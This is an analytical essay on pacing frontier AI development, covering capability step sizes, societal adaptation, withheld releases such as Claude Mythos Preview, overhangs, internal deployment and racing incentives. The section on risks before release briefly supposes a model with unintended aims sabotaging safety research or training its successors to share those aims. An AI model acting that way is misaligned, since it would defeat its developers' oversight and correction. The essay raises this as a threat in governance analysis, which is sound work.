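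Thresholds also depend on forecasts, since safeguards take time to build. Shah and colleagues propose preparing safeguards according to predictions of when a model will reach the threshold. In the example with five models, suppose the line predicts that a new model's dangerous ability will be four residual standard deviations below the threshold. If the measurements scatter normally around a straight trend, the model has about a 4% chance of exceeding the threshold when it is one step ahead and a 12% chance when it is six steps ahead. A developer that jumps six steps is therefore three times as likely to need safeguards it hasn't prepared.

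The developer can test the finished model before release, and if the test is good, it will discover the error and wait. The reply is therefore strongest where tests are weak, as Mowshowitz believes they are in biology. But even there, neither rule prevents the release if an important ability appears abruptly within a small step and the tests miss it.

A developer could also combine the rules, allowing large steps in capability far below any known threshold and only small ones near it. This would answer the complaint about harmless jumps at lower levels, at least for dangers that already have a threshold. For other dangers, the developer could not tell when it was close enough to need to take smaller steps.

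## Whether society gains from time between steps

A developer may understand its new model well and still release it before everyone else is prepared. Banks may be running software that the model can break into, and schools may be setting essays it can write. The social case for smaller steps depends on three claims all being true: that institutions, users and defenders adapt at a limited speed, that smaller steps warn them of what is coming, and that they use the time between steps. If people ignore the warnings, lengthening the gap between models from six days to six months achieves little.

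### Gradual release as a way of learning

OpenAI made the best-known case for deploying AI gradually in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It proposed to release a series of increasingly powerful models and learn from each one. This would give people and policymakers time to see the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI doubted that anyone could do this by planning ahead, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It hoped that releasing weaker models first would keep society from having only one chance to get things right.

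The argument is convenient for a company that wants to sell models, since it makes selling them part of the safety plan. But OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if deployment began to do more harm than good, for example by empowering malicious actors or "accelerating an unsafe race". It also said slowing down might be important to let society adapt, even if the technical problems didn't require it.

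*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details, stop attempts from succeeding by training staff to recognise such emails, and limit the damage from a successful attack by, for example, planting false documents among the real ones. For each new danger, society has to identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. The paper recommends staged release because it leaves more time for this work.

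Restricting access to AI models can't replace society's adaptation to them, because as the price of a given ability falls, more people can build it, including some who won't add safeguards. The computation to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

The policy researcher Helen Toner treats this falling price as a deadline. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see the ability coming and ends when it is widely available, so

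buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the ability's spread or forecasting it earlier. Toner suggests using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power and water companies improve their security, though she offers these as examples, not expert recommendations. She admits the approach could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much more dangerous. She is also much less confident that it would help against models that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

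### How step size affects the work of adapting

Smaller steps don't automatically give people more time. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index creates half a month of work for the people who have to adapt, and that they start only when a developer releases the model. Their workload then depends on the size of the steps and the speed of growth.

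| Growth and releases | Work created by each release | When people finish it | Work left over after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, one release | 7 months | 7 months later | None |
| 14 points a year, four releases | 1.75 months | 1.75 months later | None |
| 28 points a year, four releases | 3.5 months | After the next release | 2 months |
| 28 points a year, twelve releases | 1.2 months | After the next release | 2 months |

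At the slower rate of growth, dividing one large step into four cuts the longest wait for defences from seven months to less than two. At the faster rate, the work arrives faster than people can do it, and they end the year just as far behind even with more frequent releases. To keep up, they would need slower growth or more help.

Even the improvement in the first two rows depends on people being unable to prepare in advance. If they had known what the yearly model would do, they could have spent the previous year preparing for it. Small steps therefore help mostly by giving people information. Good forecasts could sometimes do the same, and so could early access for the people who have to build the defences.

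Plenty of evidence suggests that society adapts slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers became widely understood. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), complains that the US Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change beyond recognition. It is harder to tell whether people use extra time well, because developers have rarely held back a model to give people that time. OpenAI did so in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026.

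### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It released a version with 124 million weights that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Each version was two to three times as large as the one before, so OpenAI was limiting the size of each public step, which an ordinary staged release of a single model doesn't do.

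During those nine months, OpenAI gave four outside research groups early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The two largest versions scored almost the same (6.72 and 6.91), so the last step probably made little difference to how convincing the text was. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

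OpenAI controlled the timing for only about six months. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI has since called its decision to withhold GPT-2 "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the release was already gradual and that many safety experts welcomed it, given what people knew then. Brundage worked on the release, so he has a reason to defend it, but his point is fair, because a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Still, GPT-2 is a weak test of whether society gains from time between steps. Researchers studied the model during the delay, but the feared harm didn't arrive, so nobody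 found out whether their work would have protected anyone.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it to the public. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it also gave them $100 million in credits to use the model. Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for security work; the skills emerged from training in programming, reasoning and independent action, and defenders could easily have missed that.

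Mythos was a large step for cyber security ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber security benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The advance was clearest in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw, and less clear in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well.

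Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company and its partners used the first weeks of the programme. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was much slower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to its maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but the same few people had many to fix.

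The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details others would need to check its account. The count of fixed flaws was low partly because many of the reports were recent, maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic conceded that its findings were adding work to an already overloaded system.

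This is good evidence that defenders can only adapt so fast, and reasonable evidence that they would use more time if they had it. It also suggests that money and staff may help more than extra time. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a partial equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reached the public within about nine weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. In mid-May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) compared the two models. On a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a harder simulation three times, while GPT-5.5 never did. Epoch AI places GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the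 trend, close to an early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the version that Anthropic's partners received. By 12 June, Anthropic was describing GPT-5.5 as widely available.

Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many competitors would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Defenders worry most about models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that the best of these were 4 to 5 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025, but it warned that this estimate might not hold for a jump like Mythos Preview. Counting from April, a lag of 4 to 5 months would have put a comparable model with published weights in August or September. In August, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond wrote that defenders still had a narrow window to prepare for such models.

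Restricting the model also kept it from most defenders. A small hospital outside the programme, for example, got a delay but no new tools to defend itself with. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools available.

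Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue from cases like this that governments should put most of their effort into resilience. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), they estimate that restricting access gains a few months at most, because rivals catch up. They point out that programs far better than people at finding flaws have been free to download for years. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the programs a standard part of testing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions could help briefly, but they worry that politicians will prefer them to the slower work of funding defences, because a restriction puts the burden on AI companies and needs action only from the executive branch.

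### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Holding a model back is very different from withdrawing it once people depend on it. The US government's order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

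The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day. If Anthropic's account is right, the interruption helped defenders very little, because the government's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders couldn't tell what to prepare for, and comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. But Anthropic lost business because of the order, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. The interruption was also very disruptive, because Anthropic says it had already deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. That is a reason to decide before release whether society needs more time.

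### What the time is for

Amodei thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, show the faults they need to study. Opponents of a pause in 2023 often asked what anyone would do with the time, and he thinks there was no good answer then. He estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He adds that society needs time to debate how it wants to use the technology.

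The first part of this argument is about researchers rather than society. A software maintainer or a public health agency could have made good use of 2023, because installing updates faster or stockpiling masks doesn't require a deceptive AI model to study. However, Amodei's essay on policy gives a reason why early time is worth less to legislators too. In 2023 and 2024, legislators knew roughly which dangers might arise but not what form they would take, so detailed laws would probably have burdened companies without addressing the real risks. For a time, Anthropic therefore supported laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. It now wants testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block releases.

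The best reason to want time between steps, rather than simply more time, is that a weaker model can reveal a danger before a stronger one is deployed. People can then use the time to work on a particular law or repair, instead of guessing what the danger will be.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies said that society might need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the letter, found this a little vague. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) reproduces Thomas's own list, which includes better methods for understanding what happens inside models, well-funded independent auditors with plenty of practice, detailed investigations of incidents, and preparation for biological attacks.

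Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that developers used to provide this time by accident. Human researchers worked slowly enough to leave gaps between models, and outsiders used those gaps to test the last model and strengthen their systems. The gaps shrink as AI takes over more of the research, so Hammond wants developers to agree to create them deliberately. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI now also accepts that coordinated slowing might be necessary for what it calls "societal resilience" to keep pace.

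The items on these lists need very different amounts of time. An auditor might investigate an incident in weeks, while a new safety agency could take years to hire its staff. A three-month gap between models would help the auditor but would do little for the agency unless it was already being set up. Anyone who proposes a minimum interval should therefore specify which task it is meant to allow time for.

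### The cost of delayed benefits

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually allow doctors to prevent one in ten of those deaths, getting the new treatments three months late would mean around 1.5 million more deaths. Amodei takes this harm seriously even though he wants to slow down. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

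A delay between models can still harm patients, even though new drugs already reach them slowly. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. If testing always takes eight years, a drug that researchers discover three months late still reaches patients three months late.

The reply is stronger if testing is a bottleneck. Suppose trials and regulators can take on 100 new drugs a year, researchers currently supply 80, and a new model would raise the supply to 300. If the model arrives three months late, researchers discover 55 fewer drugs, but only five fewer enter testing. The other 50 would have waited in a queue. The loss is larger if the model also finds better drugs, since those could be tested first. Amodei expects AI to overload the present system in roughly this way and proposes reforms to speed it up. If the reforms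 succeed, delaying a model will do more harm.

Thomas regards delayed benefits as secondary because, unlike extinction, a delay is temporary. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at about 40%, a figure he calls very approximate. With eight billion people alive, a delay that led to 1.5 million deaths would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of everyone dying by about one in 5,000. That isn't a demanding standard for someone who shares Thomas's fears, but it assumes that people would use those three months to lower the risk. If they didn't, patients would lose their treatments and the risk would be no lower.

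A limit on jumps in capability does not always delay benefits. A developer can comply by releasing an intermediate model early, which would help patients sooner than waiting for one large release. The limit does delay benefits when the stronger model is ready and the developer has to hold it back.

### Whether gradual release undermines itself

Early releases also attract customers, investors and rivals. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the underlying GPT-3.5 technology was several months old, so the step in capability was small. Within ten weeks, Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and Google had announced a competing chatbot. OpenAI's plan for gradual learning thus helped to start a race, and three months after the launch OpenAI warned about races of that sort.

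Excitement over early models can attract enough money to significantly shorten the time society has to prepare. For example, if capability rises by 14 points a year, a 28-point rise takes two years. At 18 points a year, it takes about 19 months, so people have over five months less to prepare. They may still be better off for having seen intermediate models in the meantime, but only if the extra warning is worth more than the lost time, and nobody has measured either.

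Releasing a model doesn't ensure that people learn from it. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". Someone who has only asked a chatbot for recipes, for example, has learned little about its ability to hack a bank.

People may also get used to a danger that grows slowly. Bernardi and colleagues describe how an institution could hand over more and more of its decisions to AI without anyone meaning to give up control. Each transfer looks efficient. Eventually the work becomes too complicated for people to check, so they rely on AI to check it as well. Small steps could make this worse, because no single step seems important enough to refuse.

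Mythos Preview offers some support for this worry. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But it thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much money searching. Defenders had received gradual warning, but many acted only after a large step. Amodei similarly credits Mythos Preview with making policymakers more willing to act on AI.

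The Mythos Preview episode suggests that small steps need something to make people notice them, such as published tests, a deadline or money for repairs. It does not show that large public jumps are good for society. Mythos Preview could shock people without arming attackers because Anthropic kept it from the public, and the shock came with $100 million in credits.

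## What happens to capability that is built but not released

Anthropic kept building models while it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. By 12 June, about two months after the announcement, it had released two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under a rule that covers only deployment, a developer can hold one model back and continue to develop others, so that its private models pull further ahead of its public ones. Its next release may then be a larger jump in capability than the one it put off.

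### A six-month hold on release

Suppose the best public model scores 170 on the ECI, and its developer has just finished one that scores 173.5, an ordinary quarterly step when capability rises by 14 points a year. The developer decides to wait six months before releasing anything. If it continues development during that time, it will have a model at 180.5, and releasing that model would be a step of 10.5 points instead of 3.5. The wait adds 14 × 0.5 = 7 points to the step. If the developer stops development for those six months, the step is still 3.5 points.

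A developer that kept building models during the hold could avoid the large step by spreading the extra 7 points over four releases. If it releases a model every three months, starting when the hold ends, each release adds the usual 3.5 points plus a quarter of the backlog, for a total of 5.25. The fourth release, nine months after the hold ends, matches the developer's best model. The public never faces a step larger than 5.25 points, but the developer's staff have stronger models than anyone else for well over a year.

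Spreading a capability gain over several releases works only if releases can outpace development. Suppose a limit allows one release of 5 points each quarter, so that public capability can rise by 20 points a year. If private capability rises by 14 points a year, the developer can eventually clear its backlog. If it rises by 28, the gap between private and public models grows by 8 points a year for as long as the limit and the trend last. A limit on releases is therefore most likely to produce a large hidden lead when progress is fastest, which is when its supporters most want it to work.

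### Overhangs of computation, algorithms and capability

An overhang is capability, computation or know-how that has accumulated unused and that someone could quickly bring into use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. They were writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, in response to Pachocki's suggestion that developers agree on levels of pretraining loss and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The kind of overhang depends on what developers can still do under the restraint.

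| Restraint | What developers can still do | What accumulates | How they could bring it into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on computation for AI research | Buy chips and use them for customers | Computation | Move the chips back to research |
| A limit on pretraining loss | Find better training methods | Algorithms | Complete a new training run |
| A delay before deployment | Train stronger models | Capability | Give people access |

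Unused capability is the quickest of these to bring into use. The largest training runs take months, but a developer can open access to a finished model in a day. Unused algorithms are probably the easiest to lose control of, since a training method may fill only a few pages. Larsen and colleagues worry that such methods could leak to other developers, and that a company that broke the agreement could very quickly get back close to the original trend. According to Lorica, Kaplan is similarly concerned that a limit on pretraining would give developers time to find better ways to train models, and a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

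Larsen and colleagues modelled how capability would develop under different restraints, assuming a cap on general capability. They note that Pachocki's version would build up somewhat less overhang, because developers could continue to improve their models after pretraining. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares how two other policies would slow progress over time. One reserves minimum shares of computation for customers and for safety research, and the other lets developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at lower capability and slower progress at higher capability. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most useful late in the process, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. It therefore criticises fixed shares of computation, because most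 of the time they gain comes early. It expects both policies to work less well than a properly run limit on each company's assessed level of risk.

### Whether catch-up cancels the time gained

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the effect of faster progress later outweighs the serial time the delay gains. Serial time is calendar time in which each piece of research can build on the last, and hiring more people is a poor substitute for it.

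A hypothetical example shows what their test depends on. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 28 points away and developers gain 14 points a year, so they would reach it in 24 months. They agree to go at half speed for a year, which leaves them 7 points behind the old trend when the agreement ends. If they then catch up, they do so at double the normal rate.

| What happens after the agreement ends | Dangerous level reached | Time gained | Period of doubled growth |
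|---|---|---|---|
| Progress resumes at the old rate | Month 30 | 6 months | None |
| Developers recover half the lost ground | Month 27 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Developers recover all of it | Month 24 | None | 6 months |

In the second case, people weigh three extra months against three months in which everything changes twice as fast. In the third, they get the faster change and no extra time, though they did spend longer with weaker models. The forum post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains that this could be worse than steady growth because safety researchers would have less time to work with the newest models, and society would have less time to get used to each level of capability before the next arrived.

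AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts the first and third cases and says the truth is probably somewhere between them. It also considers whether a restraint would end suddenly or gradually. If governments raised a limit by a few points at a time, developers could have the ability to catch up but not the permission. Larsen and colleagues make the same point and add that some limits might stay in place.

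The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that developers probably wouldn't catch up quickly and fully after a pause in large training runs. Progress depends on hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, and a company that can't do large runs has less reason to invest in each of these. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some quantitative support. In its model, investment in computation also drives algorithmic progress, so time horizons grow in proportion to computation, and fewer unused methods pile up when computation grows more slowly. Given OpenAI's projection of its own computation, the model predicts a seven-year delay in reaching a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability. However, the model assumes that AI systems can't rapidly improve their own algorithms without more chips, which was easier to assume in 2025 than it is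 now.

These arguments concern restraints on training and offer little reassurance about holding back releases alone. The stronger model already exists, so the public can go from the old level of capability to the new one on the day the hold ends. The hold may still be worthwhile, as it arguably was for the maintainers who used the delay to fix software flaws. But it gains time only for people outside the company, and how the developer ends the hold determines whether they then face a large jump.

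### How far internal models run ahead

Nobody outside the companies can reliably measure the gap between internal and public models. The clearest published figures suggest that it was fairly short, at least at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's internal model from August scored slightly lower on the company's own version of the index than Opus 5.5, which it released the following month. The public therefore had a stronger model within weeks, although Anthropic may also have had better ones that it didn't report. OpenAI has disclosed a loss value for one internal model, but this is not a capability score for the finished system. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plot that model separately and leave it out of their trend.

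Internal models also affect estimates of how fast capabilities are improving. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace. Anyone who used only public models to decide how large a normal step in capability should be would have set it slightly too low.

Even with the same model, a developer's staff can do more than its customers. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computation to their own AI use as the public has. The figure is rough, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model for weeks on one problem, which few customers could afford. Comparing scores therefore understates the gap between what the two groups can achieve.

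### Risks before release

Developers usually decide how safe a model has to be when they are about to sell it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk evaluations inform decisions about product releases, but the most advanced systems often go into internal use first. A check at release then comes after the model has already written code, run experiments and used the company's systems. The attack on Hugging Face happened during this kind of internal use.

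*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and security among the risks of internal deployment. A dishonest employee could use the model without the filters applied to customers, or a thief could take the weights. The paper also includes the risk that a few people inside a company could gain great power from a system that nobody outside knows about. A limit on public releases does nothing to prevent any of this, and it could widen the gap between a stolen or misused model and the models everyone else has.

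The most distinctive risk comes from using a model to build its successors. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's own estimate in September. If a model had aims that its developer didn't intend, it could sabotage safety research or train the next model to share those aims. The AI Futures Project considers it worth delaying the point at which models become able to do this. A customer can stop using a faulty model, but a fault passed on through training could persist in every later model, including those that the developer eventually releases in small, permitted steps.

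There is no public evidence that a model has done this, but outsiders are badly placed to find out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that internal use without proper governance could leave society less prepared, since people can't adapt to a system they have never encountered.

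### What outsiders lose when a model stays private

One case shows what release adds to a company's assurances. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report to rely on.

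METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because Opus 4.6 had been public for some time by then. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. Testers can evaluate a private model if the company gives them access, but the lack of public reports is only evidence if many independent people have used the model.

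METR had much better access to later models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

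That review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Outsiders can therefore scrutinize internal models, but this review depended on an invitation and came too late to influence that release.

### Comparing the remedies

Counting internal use as deployment would close the most obvious loophole. A developer could no longer use a model for its own research if that model was too far ahead of the public baseline. Lawmakers might not need a new definition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

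The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule goes further and reverses the usual order, giving the public each model before AI researchers can use it. The researchers' tools would be 10.5 points behind the newest model if progress is 14 points a year, and 21 points behind if it is 28. The rule therefore has little effect unless progress is fast, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research have less reason to oppose it. At 14 points a year, the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out amounts to about half a point.

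The best objection is that outsiders can't verify compliance by watching what a company releases. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run the forbidden model on computers that nobody monitors. So even a rule that never mentions computation would need auditors to account for most of the company's chips. Exemptions make their job harder. Developers have to use a new model to test it, and ideally could also use it for safety research and monitoring, but an auditor would have to distinguish those uses from using it to make the next model more capable.

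**Releasing intermediate models** is easier to check and directly reduces the size of the next step. It also gives outsiders the kind of experience that METR found useful with Opus 4.6. But if a developer is holding a model back because it is dangerous, a slightly weaker one may be dangerous too. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber security, so a model halfway between it and the trend would still have been more than three months ahead. OpenAI in effect supplied that intermediate model by releasing GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic was withholding its own model. This gave defenders a more gradual increase to adapt to, but it also gave attackers some of the abilities that Anthropic had been keeping from them. An intermediate release is better suited to general worries about surprise than to a particular danger the developer has already identified.

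**Reporting on internal models** would let people prepare without giving anyone access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that existing rules touch on internal use but don't specify what developers should disclose about it. It proposes items for public documents and for confidential reports to regulators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers measures of how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computation. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company.

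The information most useful to a regulator is often also the most useful to a competitor, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence in METR's assessment of the company. Confidential reports avoid this problem, but then the public has to trust the regulator's judgement as well as the company's. Even a complete report does not narrow the gap between the capability a company has built and what it has released.

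**Slowing development itself** is the only one of the four that reduces how much capability can accumulate. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computation for research that makes models more capable. Their illustrative company uses 64%. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another very rapidly. They don't expect a year to be enough and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to growth in research computation, which is some independent reason to think a cap would work.

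elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, tentatively rate such caps as equal to or slightly better than delays on the use of new models for research. Politics aside, they would prefer both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the delay has more effect in the long run. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers to block internal deployment.

A cap creates an overhang of computation, but the more basic objection is that slower development means more time at each level of capability, including dangerous ones. Suppose a model at one level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month. At half speed, the developer spends twice as many months at that level, so the total risk rises unless the extra time cuts the monthly risk to 0.5% or less.

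Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model of this trade-off to ask whether the computation for additional safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the starting risk is high, and from 25% to 14% if it is low. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

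If that is right, developers could get nearly all of the safety benefit without slowing down. The result depends heavily on how much safety research extra computation can produce, which nobody knows, and the model includes only catastrophes and the services customers lose. It also doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Internal models would stay as far ahead of public ones as they are now, and customers would have less computation to learn what the public ones can do.

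## Why competition makes restraint difficult

A developer gives its rivals time to overtake it when it slows its research, keeps a new model away from its own staff or releases a weaker version first. Even if it would prefer that every developer take small steps in capability, it may take a large one because it expects its rivals to. Game theory can show when this happens and what would prevent it.

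### A game with two developers

Suppose there are only two developers, and each must choose between a small step and a jump without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including its profits and the damage it would suffer if its own model went badly wrong.

| | B takes a small step | B jumps |
|---|---|---|
| A takes a small step | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
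| A jumps | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between jumping to a far more capable model and holding back by taking a small step. If B holds back, A gets 8 by jumping and 6 by holding back. If B jumps, A gets 4 by jumping and 3 by holding back. A does better by jumping in either case, and so does B. Both therefore jump and get 4, when each would have got 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to hold back wouldn't help, because A gains most from jumping when B keeps its word.

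Now suppose that any developer who jumps loses 3, perhaps through a fine or lost customers. Jumping alone then earns 5 instead of 8, and jumping together earns 1 each instead of 4. A small step is now better whatever the other developer does. It earns 6 rather than 5 if the other also takes a small step, and 3 rather than 1 if the other jumps. Both developers therefore take small steps and earn 6 each, without either incurring the loss.

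The penalty has to be more than 2 for this to work. At 1.5, a developer that expected its rival to hold back would still jump, because 6.5 is more than 6. The penalty also has to be likely. If regulators catch only half of all jumps, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5 per jump, which is too low to deter that developer.

Developers release models repeatedly, which gives them another reason for restraint. Suppose each of two developers takes small steps until the other jumps, then jumps in every later round. The first to jump gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 points in every later one. Jumping first therefore brings no net gain if each developer values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But developers have to be able to see each other's jumps, and they have to expect the contest to continue, because a developer that thinks the next model will decide it has no reason to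 worry about losses in later rounds.

Whether real developers face this dilemma depends on payoffs that nobody knows. Even without a regulator's penalty, a company might expect accidents and lawsuits from a jump to lower its payoff by 3, and so hold back out of self-interest. The dilemma is more likely if most of the harm would fall on other people, or if being first is worth a great deal.

### A race with many teams

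Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a race in which being first matters enormously. In their model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

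For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.7 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.3, and there is then a 70% chance of disaster. A less capable team wins less often if µ is large, because the difference in capability is usually too big to make up by lowering its safety level.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

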